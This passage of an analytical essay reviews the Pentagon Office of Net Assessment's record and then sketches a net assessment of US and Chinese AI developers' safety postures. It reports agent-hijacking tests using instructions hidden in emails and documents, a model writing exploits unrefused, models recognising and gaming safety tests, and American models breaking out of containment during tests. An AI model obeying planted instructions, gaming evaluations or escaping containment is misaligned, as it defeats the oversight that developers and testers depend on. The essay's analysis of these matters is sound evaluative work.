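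It is harder to say how much credit ONA deserves for the change. Krepinevich credits ONA's assessment for the CIA's revised estimate. But in his own paper, Marshall wrote that the CIA was already "much less confident" in the low figure by September 1975, and he cited new intelligence as one reason for doubt. The agency might well have revised its figure without him. ONA has a better claim to a later contribution. *The Brain of the Pentagon*, a tribute in Defense One by one of Marshall's former associates, describes how he hired émigré Soviet economists whom most Western economists had ignored. Their work led to a sharp cut, in the mid-1980s, in the American estimate of the size of the Soviet economy, which implied that the same army was a heavier burden than previously thought.

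Desch doubts that the CIA was as wrong as Marshall's admirers say. A study he quotes from the CIA's own journal found that by the mid-1970s the agency had made clear in its publications that the Soviet Union would not become the leading economic power. The National Interest's *The CIA Vindicated* adds that the agency warned of Soviet economic weakness throughout the 1980s. Both points are fair, but an agency can see that an economy is weak and still misjudge how much of it goes to the military. Desch is less fair when he writes that Marshall consistently thought the Soviets used their resources more efficiently than the Americans did. In the 1975 paper, Marshall argued that Soviet arms production was probably less efficient than the CIA believed.

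Krepinevich says the finding showed that time was on America's side, so the United States did not have to negotiate from weakness. He doesn't name a negotiation or budget that the finding changed.

### Bombers and Soviet air defence

President Carter cancelled the B-1 bomber in 1977, partly because American missiles could already reach the Soviet Union. ONA considered how the bomber would affect Soviet spending. The Soviets had more than 37,000 miles of border to defend and tended to spend heavily on air defence, so they would probably keep doing so if the United States kept building bombers. Building them was a cost-imposing strategy, one chosen because it leads a rival to spend heavily on something that threatens you little. According to Krepinevich, the Reagan administration revived the B-1 in 1981 partly because of ONA's analysis. American analysts later calculated that the Soviets had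 spent about ten times as much on air defence as the United States had spent on bombers, and still could not have stopped an American air attack.

The ten-to-one ratio is less impressive than it looks because it counts all Soviet spending on air defence, whatever the reason for it. If the Soviets would have spent nine-tenths of that money anyway, American bombers caused only the remaining tenth, which is about what the bombers cost.

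The Soviet Union would probably have spent much of this money on air defences anyway. The habit Balzer describes went back to 1945, long before the B-1. The Soviet Union also faced a great many American and allied aircraft, which gave it an ordinary reason to buy air defences.

Desch thinks Marshall contradicted himself. In his early work, Marshall criticised the idea that each side in an arms race mainly reacts to the other, and argued that the Soviet Union's internal politics drove its choices. In 1999 he wrote that "every action creates a reaction". If Soviet bureaucrats were going to do what they always did, it is not obvious how an American bomber could influence their choices. A defender of Marshall could reply that habits determine how an organisation reacts. For example, an air defence service that already feared bombers would use each new one to argue for more money.

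That reply is plausible and testable. If the B-1 mattered, Soviet spending on air defence should have eased after Carter cancelled the bomber and picked up after Reagan revived it. Krepinevich does not give the yearly figures needed to check this. In their 1986 estimate, the two intelligence agencies found that growth in total Soviet military spending had slowed since 1974, with no obvious jump after 1981, although a shift toward air defence could easily go unseen in the total. ONA had correctly identified a lasting Soviet habit, but there is only weak evidence that the United States exploited it and that the Soviets wasted much more money as a result.

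### Precision weapons

Marshall's interest in precision weapons started with Soviet military writers, who were discussing a "military technical revolution" in the 1970s. In 1988 ONA helped bring together a commission that included Kissinger and the nuclear strategist Albert Wohlstetter. It concluded that better sensors, guided weapons and computers would allow a new and much more effective way of fighting. Three years later the United States used such weapons to defeat Iraq quickly in the Gulf War. ONA wrote its own report on the subject in 1992, and Pentagon officials came to call the idea the "revolution in military affairs".

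Marshall was more cautious about the revolution than many of the people who took it up. In a May 1994 memorandum, printed in *Marshall at the Revolution* (2011), he called it "a hypothesis or conjecture", though a plausible one, and wrote that nobody could foresee how it would turn out. He wanted the Pentagon to spend ten to twenty years experimenting with new ways of organising and fighting. His model was the period between the world wars. The countries that did well early in the Second World War had worked out how to use their new weapons and had reorganised and trained their forces accordingly, which mattered more than owning the best equipment. He was willing to cut the size of the armed forces and, if necessary, the readiness of some units to pay for the experiments.

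He was right about much of this. The United States has used precision strikes in almost every campaign since, and China's military eventually acquired similar weapons, as ONA had warned that rivals would. ONA explained what the new weapons meant, but it did not create the American lead in them. Marshall wrote in his memorandum that William Perry, the defense secretary, traced that lead to the Carter administration, which had protected research budgets in the 1970s while cutting purchases and readiness.

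Perry took the explanation seriously enough to set up a steering group for the whole Pentagon, with Marshall in charge. It is less clear that plans changed much. Marshall complained in the same memorandum that official guidance still focused on two regional wars in the near future, with little about major rivals 20 or 30 years away. Five years later he admitted that there was still no analytic framework for judging the effects of information warfare.

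Desch also blames Marshall for encouraging the faith in high-tech warfare that Donald Rumsfeld took into the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which led to a disastrous occupation. The link is weak, because Marshall favoured smaller forces in 1994, when he saw no large threat and wanted time to experiment. His biographers say he had doubts about the plans for Iraq.

### China

ONA's early attention to China is probably its best forecast, although net assessment is supposed to avoid forecasting. According to Krepinevich, the office concluded four years before the Soviet Union collapsed that the country was in fundamental decline and that the Pentagon should start thinking about China. This was a change from 1972, when Marshall had described the competition with the Soviet Union as endless "for planning purposes". In the 1990s most people in Washington expected China to become a responsible member of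 the existing order as its economy opened. ONA's analysts thought Chinese leaders wanted the means to overturn that order, and they ran planning exercises that showed the American military had no concept for defending its Asian allies against China.

Desch accepts that China became the main strategic challenge, but he points out that many other strategists predicted this without a net assessment. He also thinks Marshall's preoccupation with China and precision weapons led him to ignore terrorism before September 11, 2001. An office of about a dozen people can't watch everything, but Bracken lists looking for neglected problems among the habits that define net assessment, and terrorism was a large neglected problem.

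The warning about China had little effect for a long time. In 2010 the Air Force and Navy set up an office to work on the problem, but rivalry between the services obstructed its work. ONA later developed a plan for defending the chain of islands from Japan to Indonesia, which Krepinevich says has influenced Japanese defence planning. A 2016 study of long wars called for much larger stocks of munitions and warned that American industry couldn't quickly produce more, but the Pentagon had not acted on this when Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022.

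### Team B

In 1976 the US government gave two teams the same evidence about Soviet nuclear forces, though for an intelligence estimate rather than a net assessment. Each year the intelligence agencies jointly wrote a National Intelligence Estimate for the president, which was the government's official judgment of those forces. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of outside advisers, thought the estimates had been too optimistic.

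The board had reason to think so. As Senator Malcolm Wallop later complained, the estimators had first judged that the Soviets would not try to build as many missiles as the United States. When the Soviets had nearly as many, the estimators judged that they were unlikely to build many more, and when they did build many more, that they would not seek decisive superiority. His complaint appears in the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978), which is the best account of what happened next.

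In August 1975 the board's chairman proposed a "competitive analysis" to President Ford. William Colby, the director of central intelligence, put it off. The board asked again in April 1976, and Colby's successor, George Bush, agreed. Three outside groups, together known as Team B, would examine the same secret data as the government's analysts, who became Team A. Two groups studied technical questions. The third, led by Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, studied Soviet objectives. Its members included Paul Nitze and Paul Wolfowitz, according to Powerbase's *Team B*. ONA did not run the exercise, but Marshall contributed to it.

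The technical groups went well. Both sides made concessions, and the Senate committee thought the outsiders had clearly helped. The group on Soviet objectives did not go well. In its report, excerpted in the National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025), the group described its task as finding out whether "a good case could be made" that Soviet aims were more ambitious than the official estimates indicated. The board helped to pick the members, who all came from one side of the argument, and the intelligence agencies sent relatively junior specialists to debate them. The group also spent much of its effort attacking old estimates, although the board and the director of central intelligence had agreed that it would write alternatives to parts of the new one. The committee concluded that the choice of members had predetermined the outcome.

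Team B finished its report on objectives on December 1, 1976, and the official estimate followed on December 21. By December 26, *The New York Times* had published an article claiming that Team B had turned the estimate around "180 degrees", a claim the committee found to be false.

The encyclopedia article *Team B* quotes the scholar Raymond Garthoff, who wrote after most of the documents became public that virtually all of Team B's criticisms had proved wrong. Team B overstated how many Backfire bombers the Soviets would build. It also described the Soviet economy as large and expanding, which would let the country arm rapidly. That is hard to reconcile with the argument Marshall had made a year earlier. If the Soviet military was already taking 10 to 20 percent of output, Team B needed to explain how Moscow would pay for much more.

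The senators disagreed about the lesson. Gary Hart called the exercise camouflage for a political effort to make the official estimate gloomier. Daniel Patrick Moynihan thought it sensible to choose critics, since the purpose was to find out why earlier estimates had failed. He compared it to asking people who had doubted the "missile gap", a Soviet lead in missiles that did not exist, to review the estimates in 1962. Wallop objected that the committee had refused to decide which team was right about the Soviet Union. He argued that nobody can judge an estimate's quality without asking whether it is accurate.

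Wallop was correct about that, though the side he was defending turned out not to be the more accurate one. Moynihan's argument applies to only part of the job. A panel of critics is well suited to finding weak points in an estimate, as the technical groups did, but badly suited to writing a replacement. The official estimators had been too optimistic for a decade, and Team B's members took this as a reason to be pessimistic about almost everything.

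Their influence lasted all the same. Moynihan noted in 1978 that their view of Soviet ambitions had gone from heresy to respectability in about a year. Nitze then helped found the Committee on the Present Danger, and several of its members later worked for Reagan.

The Senate committee still wanted more competing analyses, from panels with a real range of opinion, and it wanted analysts to state the assumptions and evidence behind each view. It also asked the National Security Council to commission net assessments, because it thought policymakers needed a comparison that the estimates did not include.

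### Contractors, audits and output

Desch's more serious charge is that ONA was never neutral. Marshall wanted the United States to prepare for a very long rivalry with the Soviet Union and to be able to fight and win a nuclear war. Desch argues that Marshall held this view for decades and pushed his insights to "their most hawkish extremes". If Desch is right, leaving recommendations out of its assessments would not have made ONA much more neutral, since readers could guess them.

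The surviving evidence supports the charge only in part. Marshall was consistent about policy, but some of his findings made the Soviets look weaker, including the heavy burden of their military and his correction of the Navy's shipbuilding figures. Desch mentions that ONA also sponsored interviews with émigrés that revealed deep ethnic divisions in the Soviet army. He reasonably asks why Marshall, knowing this, still thought an expensive arms race was necessary. Marshall's defenders answer mainly by pointing out that the United States won the Cold War.

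Desch also notes that ONA reportedly gave almost $3 million a year to Krepinevich and Watts's think tank, the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments. That was about 40 percent of the center's budget, so Krepinevich and Watts had an interest in the office's survival. Their account may still be true, but this is a reason to want independent confirmation.

The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Office of Net Assessment's Contract Administration Procedures* (2022) later sampled 23 of the 92 ONA contracts awarded between the 2016 fiscal year and late 2020, and found problems with all 23. Officials had wrongly approved $9.8 million in invoices, and ONA could not verify that it had received services worth $4.1 million. But for $9.1 million of those invoices, the fault was that the people approving them had no formal authority to do so, because a separate Pentagon contracting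 office had not appointed them on time. The audit did not find that contractors had failed to do the work.

A second review, by the DoD Office of Inspector General (2022), is more worrying for anyone who wants to copy the method. It reported that ONA had no written procedures for choosing, producing or checking its own studies. The director replied that such rules had no merit for this kind of work, and his staff thought they could restrict creativity. The inspectors also found that ONA had paid $360,603 for an outside study of American military strategy after both reviewers rated the proposal "marginal", which should have ruled it out. ONA also paid the Hudson Institute, a think tank, $648,728 for a study called "Civilization and Barbarism in Future World Politics". One reviewer had read that proposal five times without working out its purpose, and wrote that he would hide the finished report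 from most of the department.

Marshall's admirers would say that looking in unusual places involves some waste. In the Defense One tribute, his former associate recalls that he did not mind paying for "dry holes". This is reasonable for research, where a few successes can make up for many failures. But it works only if somebody keeps track of both, and the inspectors found that ONA did not even keep records of all the proposals it had turned down.

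In his speech *Office of Net Assessment*, Senator Chuck Grassley (2022) called ONA a "slush fund" for irrelevant and political research. He said its director had admitted in 2018 that it had not produced a net assessment since 2007. The Washington Times (2019) had reported similar admissions by ONA officials, and complaints from an employee, Adam Lovinger, that expensive academic papers were crowding out the classified assessments. But the inspector general's staff reviewed 29 ONA products from 2016 to 2020 and found that four were labelled net assessments, and ONA reported issuing two in 2020 alone.

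Both sides may be roughly right. The inspectors counted preliminary assessments as well as finished ones, and much of their evidence dates from after the director's admission. They also found that a full assessment can take six to eight years, so an office with 14 staff would never have produced many. But if the admission was accurate, most of the gap came before Marshall retired in 2015, so his admirers can't blame most of it on his successor.

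The people who received ONA's work seem to have liked it. The five senior Pentagon officials the inspectors interviewed all thought the office useful, and one said that an ONA study had saved him from commissioning his own. When the defense secretary Chuck Hagel considered closing the office in 2013, six of his predecessors from both parties wrote to dissuade him, saying it had "repeatedly paid enormous dividends". They had read the classified work, which most critics had not. But when Desch checked the memoirs of the defense secretaries Marshall had served, he found that only two mentioned Marshall, and only Rumsfeld's did so with real enthusiasm.

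### Why the record is hard to score

Desch wrote in 2014 that ONA had produced roughly 25 net assessments and that only one, the 1992 report on precision weapons, had been declassified. Outsiders therefore know the office mainly through the four stories its alumni tell most often. An office that produces 25 assessments and pays for hundreds of other studies is likely to be right about some important things by chance or ordinary competence. Judging whether ONA did better than that would require seeing the assessments that turned out wrong, which nobody has an incentive to publicise. The Washington Examiner's *So Long, Yoda* quotes Krepinevich and Watts's judgment that Marshall's work was "remarkably prescient", but readers without a security clearance cannot check this against the full set of assessments.

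A reviewer with clearance could do much better by comparing each assessment's conclusions with what the CIA and the armed services believed on the same date, then finding out what the defense secretary did next. Desch asked for a systematic review in 2014. Such a review could establish whether ONA was right more often than the rest of the government, and whether it was right earlier.

It would be less useful for showing what ONA changed. The CIA was already losing confidence in its estimate of the Soviet burden when Marshall published his own. The Reagan administration was expanding most of the armed forces in 1981, and it might have revived the B-1 whatever ONA thought about Soviet air defence. ONA seems to have been right about China well before most of Washington, but the Pentagon did little about it for about twenty years.

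## What would a net assessment of AI safety postures contain?

ONA's best-supported finding about Soviet air defence was that the service consistently spent heavily, and this holds whatever one thinks about who profited. The case for using net assessment on AI rests mostly on the hope that it would produce similar findings about what developers and states usually do when caution requires them to give something up. An AI developer is a large organisation, and its safety staff, sales staff and government all want different things from the same model. The worst accidents have not happened, so nobody has statistics on them. Marshall faced both difficulties when he studied nuclear forces.

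An assessor would therefore begin by asking what a developer rewards its teams for, which groups inside it want speed, which want caution, and who wins when they disagree. The assessor would also ask what the company thinks its advantage is and how it reacted the last time a rival pulled ahead. Outsiders have partly answered a few of these questions. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly report card on AI companies from the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, criticised OpenAI because the company's leaders can override its Safety Advisory Group. The index's panel could not tell which internal body at Google DeepMind, if any, can halt a deployment without the executives' agreement.

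The answers would help a government negotiate with a rival as well as compete with it. A government that knows which Chinese offices worry about losing control of AI, and what they fear from the United States, can propose rules that China might keep.

The United States and China are the obvious pair to compare. Each has several developers that behave quite differently, so averaging across each country's developers would hide most of what an official needs to know.

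### Aims and computing power

The leading American developers openly say they are trying to build AI that can do most kinds of intellectual work at least as well as people. Chinese officials talk more about putting AI to use. At the 2026 World AI Conference in Shanghai, China spoke of bringing AI into every industry and helping poorer countries catch up, according to the Chinese editors' introduction in Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026).

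Not all Chinese developers seem to follow the official line. If they did, most of the danger from very advanced AI would come from the American side. The Future of Life Institute kept DeepSeek in its index because of the company's sustained investment in research toward superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, even though none of its models was among the ten most capable at the time. An assessor should probably record different aims for the Chinese state and for DeepSeek, whose aim looks rather like OpenAI's.

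Computing power is the most familiar asymmetry. The United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and American developers have much more computing power than Chinese ones. Analysts usually compare chips to predict who will lead. To compare safety postures, they would also need to know how much of its computing power each developer uses to test and monitor its own models. Anthropic's search for further break-ins covered hundreds of millions of transcripts, and a developer short of chips might be unwilling to use them for a search that large.

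Scarcity has also pushed Chinese developers to economise. Huxiu published a translation of a report by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, which attributed the low prices of Chinese models partly to efficient computing and compressed models. Some cost as little as a seventeenth of the price of comparable American models. Low running costs matter a good deal once a developer has given a model away, because they allow more people to run it.

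### How large is the capability gap?

In April 2026 CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and concluded that it was about eight months behind the best American models. CAISI (2026) based the estimate on a technique from educational testing. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ, each task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)).

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has an even chance of solving it. CAISI estimated the abilities and difficulties from the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. The benchmarks covered cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics, and each field counted equally.

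CAISI then put the abilities on a scale where an extra 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of success on a given task were about 14 times V4's. On a task that V4 would solve half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

DeepSeek's own results suggested a gap of only two months, because V4 roughly matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on the benchmarks DeepSeek reported. Both sets of results could be accurate, because the gap depends on the test. V4 scored 90% on GPQA-Diamond, a public set of graduate-level science questions, against 96% for GPT-5.5, but 44% against 78% on PortBench, a private software test that CAISI built. CAISI's figure is the better one because the best models score close to full marks on many public tests, which leaves little room to tell them apart, and developers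 can train for those tests, intentionally or not. CAISI also committed to its set of benchmarks before seeing the results.

The next estimate, from CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), was a smaller gap of six months. The testers judged that GLM-5.2, released in June, had about the same overall ability as GPT-5.2, released the previous December. In cybersecurity it matched Opus 4.6, which had come out only four months before it. Z.ai had claimed that the model fell between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on coding, but it scored 42% on PortBench, against 61% for Opus 4.8. The think tank report that Huxiu translated gave a range of three to twelve months, which includes all of these estimates.

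Kimi K3, released in July, did worse at hacking than those figures might suggest. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that British and American testers scored it at 32% on the browser-software tasks, while the top American models averaged 76.2%. According to NIST, Kimi K3 achieved the most serious result, running any code it chose on the target's machine, in none of the 41 tasks, and the best American models did so in about 20. Then in August, Z.ai announced that its new GLM-5.3 had beaten Anthropic's Mythos 5 on a leading cybersecurity benchmark (*New Chinese model adds to AI competition*, Semafor, 2026).

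Within a month, headlines reported both that Chinese models were far behind American ones at hacking and that a Chinese model had overtaken the American ones. Part of an assessor's job is to explain why both headlines could appear. They were about different models, and one result came from government testers while the other came from the company selling the model. Even the government's estimate of Kimi K3's overall hacking ability rested on a single benchmark.

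All of these estimates also compare released models. Unreleased models matter at least as much for alignment risk, and nobody outside the companies can say how far apart those are.

### Open and closed release

Most leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights, the numbers learned in training that are needed to run a model. The leading American developers keep theirs private and sell access. When the US government objected to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models in June 2026, the company could take them offline. Z.ai could not do the same with GLM-5.2, because it does not control the copies other people have downloaded.

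Safeguards are also weaker once the weights are public. GLM-5.2 refused most of the thirty plainly malicious hacking requests that CAISI gave it. But when the testers asked it to build working exploits for ten known software flaws, without stating a malicious purpose, it never refused. It also answered sensitive biological questions more often than the American models did. These results show how easily someone could misuse the model by prompting alone. A user who runs it on their own machines can also remove the refusals.

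GLM-5.2 did well in the same tests on agent hijacking, in which an agent follows instructions that an attacker has hidden in material it reads, such as an email. CAISI tried 31 publicly known attacks, delivered through emails, calendar entries and documents, and none succeeded against GLM-5.2. It also resisted attacks that an automated system designed for it for longer than other open-weight models did, though not for as long as the American models.

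Z.ai was more careful with its next model. It released GLM-5.3 on August 14 but held back the weights for two weeks while vetted security partners tested it, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. OpenAI and Anthropic have a stricter policy, permanently requiring organisations to register before using the models most capable of hacking. But two weeks is long enough to find an obvious problem, and the delay is evidence that at least one Chinese developer will accept a small commercial cost for safety.

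Governments can test an openly released model without asking its developer. CAISI downloaded Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers, whereas it needs the developer's consent to test an unreleased American model. A US official can therefore examine a published Chinese model more freely than the most advanced American one, but will learn much less about how the Chinese company works.

### State rules and testing

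Federal testing in the United States is voluntary, as the June 2026 executive order made clear. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI, some of which have yet to take effect. Chinese developers work under binding national laws, local rules, voluntary standards and official guidance.

China's guidance now covers alignment risk. In September 2025, a Chinese standards committee and the national computer emergency centre issued version 2.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework, which made preventing loss of control one of its principles. The framework isn't a law, and a developer could agree with all of it without running any particular test.

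China's binding rules focus far more on political content, and they seem to work. When CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model, in late 2025, it found heavy censorship in Chinese but relatively little in English, Spanish or Arabic. Moonshot had presumably tailored the model to satisfy a regulator. If China cared as much about loss of control, it could probably get its developers to test for that too. Washington would find that harder, since it has mostly asked its developers to volunteer.

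Chinese institutions have also done comparative testing. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a government-backed institute, published a study of Chinese and American models covering seven dangers, including hacking, deception, self-replication and uncontrolled AI research. The study applied a framework that the laboratory had written with Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety. The framework sets a "yellow line" as an early warning for each danger and a "red line" that no model should cross. No model crossed a red line. Most stayed below the yellow line for self-replication and deception, but some reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, crossed it. The study is too old to describe the agents of 2026, but both countries could still use its method of putting the same questions to each side's models.

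Western testing has been lopsided. A former head of AI diplomacy at the State Department writes in Just Security that Kimi K3 was the first Chinese model to get its own assessment from UK AISI, which had been operating since 2023. The author recalls that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release in early 2025, but the results languished inside the government. The author also argues that American developers evaluate their models rigorously and document them extensively, while Chinese developers do neither. That somewhat overstates the contrast, given Z.ai's two-week delay, but the difference in documentation is real.

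### Safety work inside the companies

The AI Safety Index is the most thorough public attempt to compare developers' safety postures. For the July 2026 edition, the Future of Life Institute collected evidence on nine companies up to June 3, using 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance, and information sharing. Most of the evidence came from public documents. The institute also sent each company a survey, which five returned. Seven independent experts graded the companies in the areas they knew about, using fixed standards but weighing the indicators as they saw fit. The institute then averaged their grades on a scale where 4.0 is an A and 2.0 is a C.

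The December scores below come from the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025).

| Developer | Home country | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | United States | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | United States | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Meta | United States | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | China | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | 0.98 | 0.87 |
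| xAI | United States | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | China | 1.02 | 0.47 |
| Mistral | France | not graded | 0.33 |

The five American companies averaged 1.78 in July and the three Chinese companies averaged 0.74, a gap of about one full grade. Anthropic and xAI, both American, were two full grades apart, and xAI scored below two of the three Chinese companies. An official who knew only that a developer was American would therefore know rather little about its safety posture.

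The changes in scores since December deserve less weight than the ranking. The institute added two indicators and one reviewer, so differences of a tenth of a point mean almost nothing. DeepSeek's and xAI's larger drops may reflect worse practice, but they may also reflect missing surveys. Neither company returned one this time, though xAI always had before.

The reviewers' comments are more informative than the grades. The reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI. They credited Z.ai with some safety research built into its products and some preparation for incidents, and Alibaba with disclosing more than its Chinese peers about its models' tendency toward misaligned behaviour. But none of the three Chinese companies had published a full safety framework, a document that sets out which dangers a company tests for and what it will do if it finds one. The reviewers thought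 the Chinese companies' ratings mostly reflected Chinese regulation rather than their own efforts, and described a strategy of deferring entirely to government guidance on very advanced AI as "complete passivity".

In existential safety, which covers plans for keeping control of such systems, Anthropic and OpenAI got a D+, Google DeepMind a D, and all the other companies an F. This is the area closest to alignment risk, and the American leaders have only a small advantage in it, because their plans are inadequate even though the other companies have no publicly visible plans.

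The index has no figures for how many people each company employs on safety or how much computing they get, so an assessor still could not compare either. A company that works hard on safety but publishes nothing will also score badly, which could affect Chinese developers in particular if they report more to their regulators than to the public. Better tests would help, but *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models are also getting better at recognising when somebody is testing them.

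### Security of model weights

Nobody outside the companies can compare how well they protect their model weights. The Future of Life Institute left the subject out of its index because companies rarely disclose what they spend on it. An assessor with access to classified intelligence might do better, which is one of the strongest reasons to do the assessment inside a government.

The two sides also have different things to protect. An American developer whose weights are stolen loses its main asset, and the thief gets a model that may still lack the safeguards meant for customers. A Chinese developer that plans to publish its weights within a few weeks has much less to lose from theft, although it still has to protect its unreleased models.

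A rival can also copy much of what a model does without stealing it, by asking it many questions and training another model on the answers. The House Homeland Security Committee concluded that much of China's apparent progress rests on abilities extracted from American models in this way, and that American firms were helping to supply Chinese developers with training data. The committee had an interest in that conclusion, since it was recommending penalties for extraction, and "much" is imprecise. If the committee is right, however, a developer that guards its weights perfectly may still be giving away a good part of its model's abilities.

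### Commercial pressure

Z.ai became the first major Chinese AI developer to go public when it listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. CAISI reports that the company's market value rose from $7 billion to $65 billion by mid-July, on 2025 revenue of $105 million. Investors paying about 600 times a year's revenue must have expected very fast growth. Z.ai needs each new model to look close to the American leaders, which may help explain why its own account of GLM-5.2 was more flattering than CAISI's. A long delay for safety testing would be expensive for a company in that position.

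The House Homeland Security Committee sees open release as a deliberate Chinese strategy, backed by state policy and capital, to make other countries dependent on Chinese models. It compares the models to the cheap Huawei telecoms equipment that American carriers kept buying after Congress warned against it. This view has some merit, but Marshall would have told the committee to consider the companies' own reasons as well. A smaller developer with fewer chips can win users by giving its model away, whether or not Beijing has a strategy.

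American companies feel the pressure too, but respond differently. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause development on their own if their models approached a dangerous threshold. Some made the promise depend on what competitors do, according to the Future of Life Institute. Anthropic and OpenAI have since said they support having the option to pause, and the head of Google DeepMind has said he would support a pause. But they would stop only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time under terms everyone could verify.

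### What the comparison adds

Chinese developers publish their model weights and are some months behind American developers, who keep theirs private. An assessor would ask what kind of danger each combination of openness and capability creates, whereas an official reading a list of these facts might count one point against each side.

Suppose a developer six months behind the leaders openly releases a model with a serious alignment flaw. Thousands of people may have copies before anyone notices, and nobody can recall or repair them all. But the leaders have had models of similar ability for six months, so defenders have had time to prepare. If the leaders found the same flaw in their own models and reported it, the developer could also have looked for it before release. The capability gap is therefore also a warning period, and if it shrank from eight months to four, open release would become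 more dangerous even if Chinese safeguards stayed the same.

Now suppose that a leader keeps its weights but uses its newest model to do its own AI research. Only one company has the model, so it can shut the model down if it notices a problem. But nobody has seen a model of that ability before, and outsiders may not know that it exists. A flaw in the model could also affect the next one, which it helps to build. The Hugging Face attack was a mild case of the first danger, since it came mainly from an internal research model and OpenAI was slow to detect it. The index's reviewers told OpenAI to evaluate the risks of internal use before such use becomes widespread.

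These two dangers need different remedies, because testing a model before its public release would help a good deal with the follower but come too late for the leader.

An assessor also needs both sides' records to test the American companies' claim that they can't pause alone because Chinese rivals would catch up. If Chinese progress depends heavily on extracting abilities from American models, Chinese companies would also slow down when American companies stopped releasing new ones. How much they would slow down is one of the most useful things an assessor could find out, because a larger slowdown would weaken the American companies' excuse for not pausing.

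### A diagnosis, as an illustration

An illustrative diagnosis for late 2026 might run as follows. The greatest alignment risk comes from the leading American developers, because they have the most capable models, use them internally before outsiders can examine them, and failed to contain some of them in 2026. They also publish the most safety research and are the most likely to notice a new kind of failure, but their promises to stop have weakened and increasingly depend on what their rivals do. Chinese developers add a different and growing risk because they publish models that trail by roughly four to eight months, with safeguards that anyone can remove, and reveal little about how they would detect misalignment. China's main unused strength is a government that can impose the same tests on every developer, while America's is its knowledge of what to test for. Several discoveries would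 overturn this diagnosis: an unreleased Chinese model as capable as the best American ones, confidential Chinese testing for loss of control that is already rigorous, a decision by the main Chinese developers to stop publishing weights, or a case in which an American developer had halted a valuable model on its own initiative because of an alignment problem.

Some of this is obvious to anyone who follows the field. The statement about Chinese regulation is less obvious but also less well supported, because it rests on an inference from what Beijing has done about censorship to what it could do about loss of control. An assessor would want much better evidence before an official relied on it.

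### Does the comparison have a national slant?

A Chinese reader has good reason to distrust comparisons made in Washington. In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models and four American ones on 19 benchmarks. It found that DeepSeek's models were weaker on nearly all of them, more expensive, and far easier to hijack, as Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek* summarises. It also found that DeepSeek's models repeated inaccurate Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American ones. In NIST's announcement, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, who oversees CAISI, said the report clearly showed that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted".

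The editors who introduced the think tank report in Huxiu told readers that it came from adversarial thinking, did not represent objective fact, and would help people lobby Washington to hold China back. They had a point about the incentives, since an American office will please its superiors if it finds Chinese developers careless but may not if it finds the same of American ones.

The best reply is that CAISI's testers have reported results that did not suit those incentives. Seven months after Lutnick's statement, CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 cost less to use than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. It later reported that GLM-5.2 performed well against hijacking. Committing to benchmarks in advance also makes it harder to choose ones that favor one's own side. So does testing jointly with another government, as CAISI did with Britain for Kimi K3, although Britain is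 hardly neutral.

The Future of Life Institute took different precautions. It gave its reviewers an explanation of Chinese regulation so that they would not judge Chinese companies by American habits, and one of the seven reviewers, Yi Zeng, works in Beijing. Its index gave failing grades to one American, one Chinese and one French company.

None of this fully answers the objection, because bias can enter before the testing starts, when someone decides what to compare. CAISI measured censorship, on which Chinese models were bound to look bad. A Chinese government office might prefer to measure military use, which the index covers and on which its reviewers criticised Anthropic. Team B went wrong partly because of who picked its members, and an assessment of AI could likewise go wrong because of how its measures are chosen.

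Marshall's practice suggests a partial remedy: write the assessment a second time from the rival's side. An analyst in Beijing would probably start with the summer of 2026, when American models broke into outside organisations' systems during tests by American companies. He would add that American companies had weakened their promises to pause, and that Washington had explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing. All of this would be accurate. A US official who read it would better understand why Chinese negotiators might not accept lectures on safety, and would have a fairly good list of American problems to fix.

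## Can safety postures be measured well enough to compare?

A NATO analyst's count of Soviet tanks at least measured the number of tanks, though that may have been the wrong thing to count. Marshall thought the Navy was making that mistake with its ships in 1974. It is less clear what tests of AI safety measure. If a model misbehaves in 2% of the runs of some test, it may be safe, the test may not have tempted it enough, or it may have recognised the test and behaved better than it would in ordinary use. An official would want to act differently in each case, but can't tell from the 2% alone which one applies.

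An assessor can compare developers by what each company says it will do, how its models behave in tests, and how those models have behaved in actual use. Most of the quantitative evidence comes from tests.

### How often do agents cheat?

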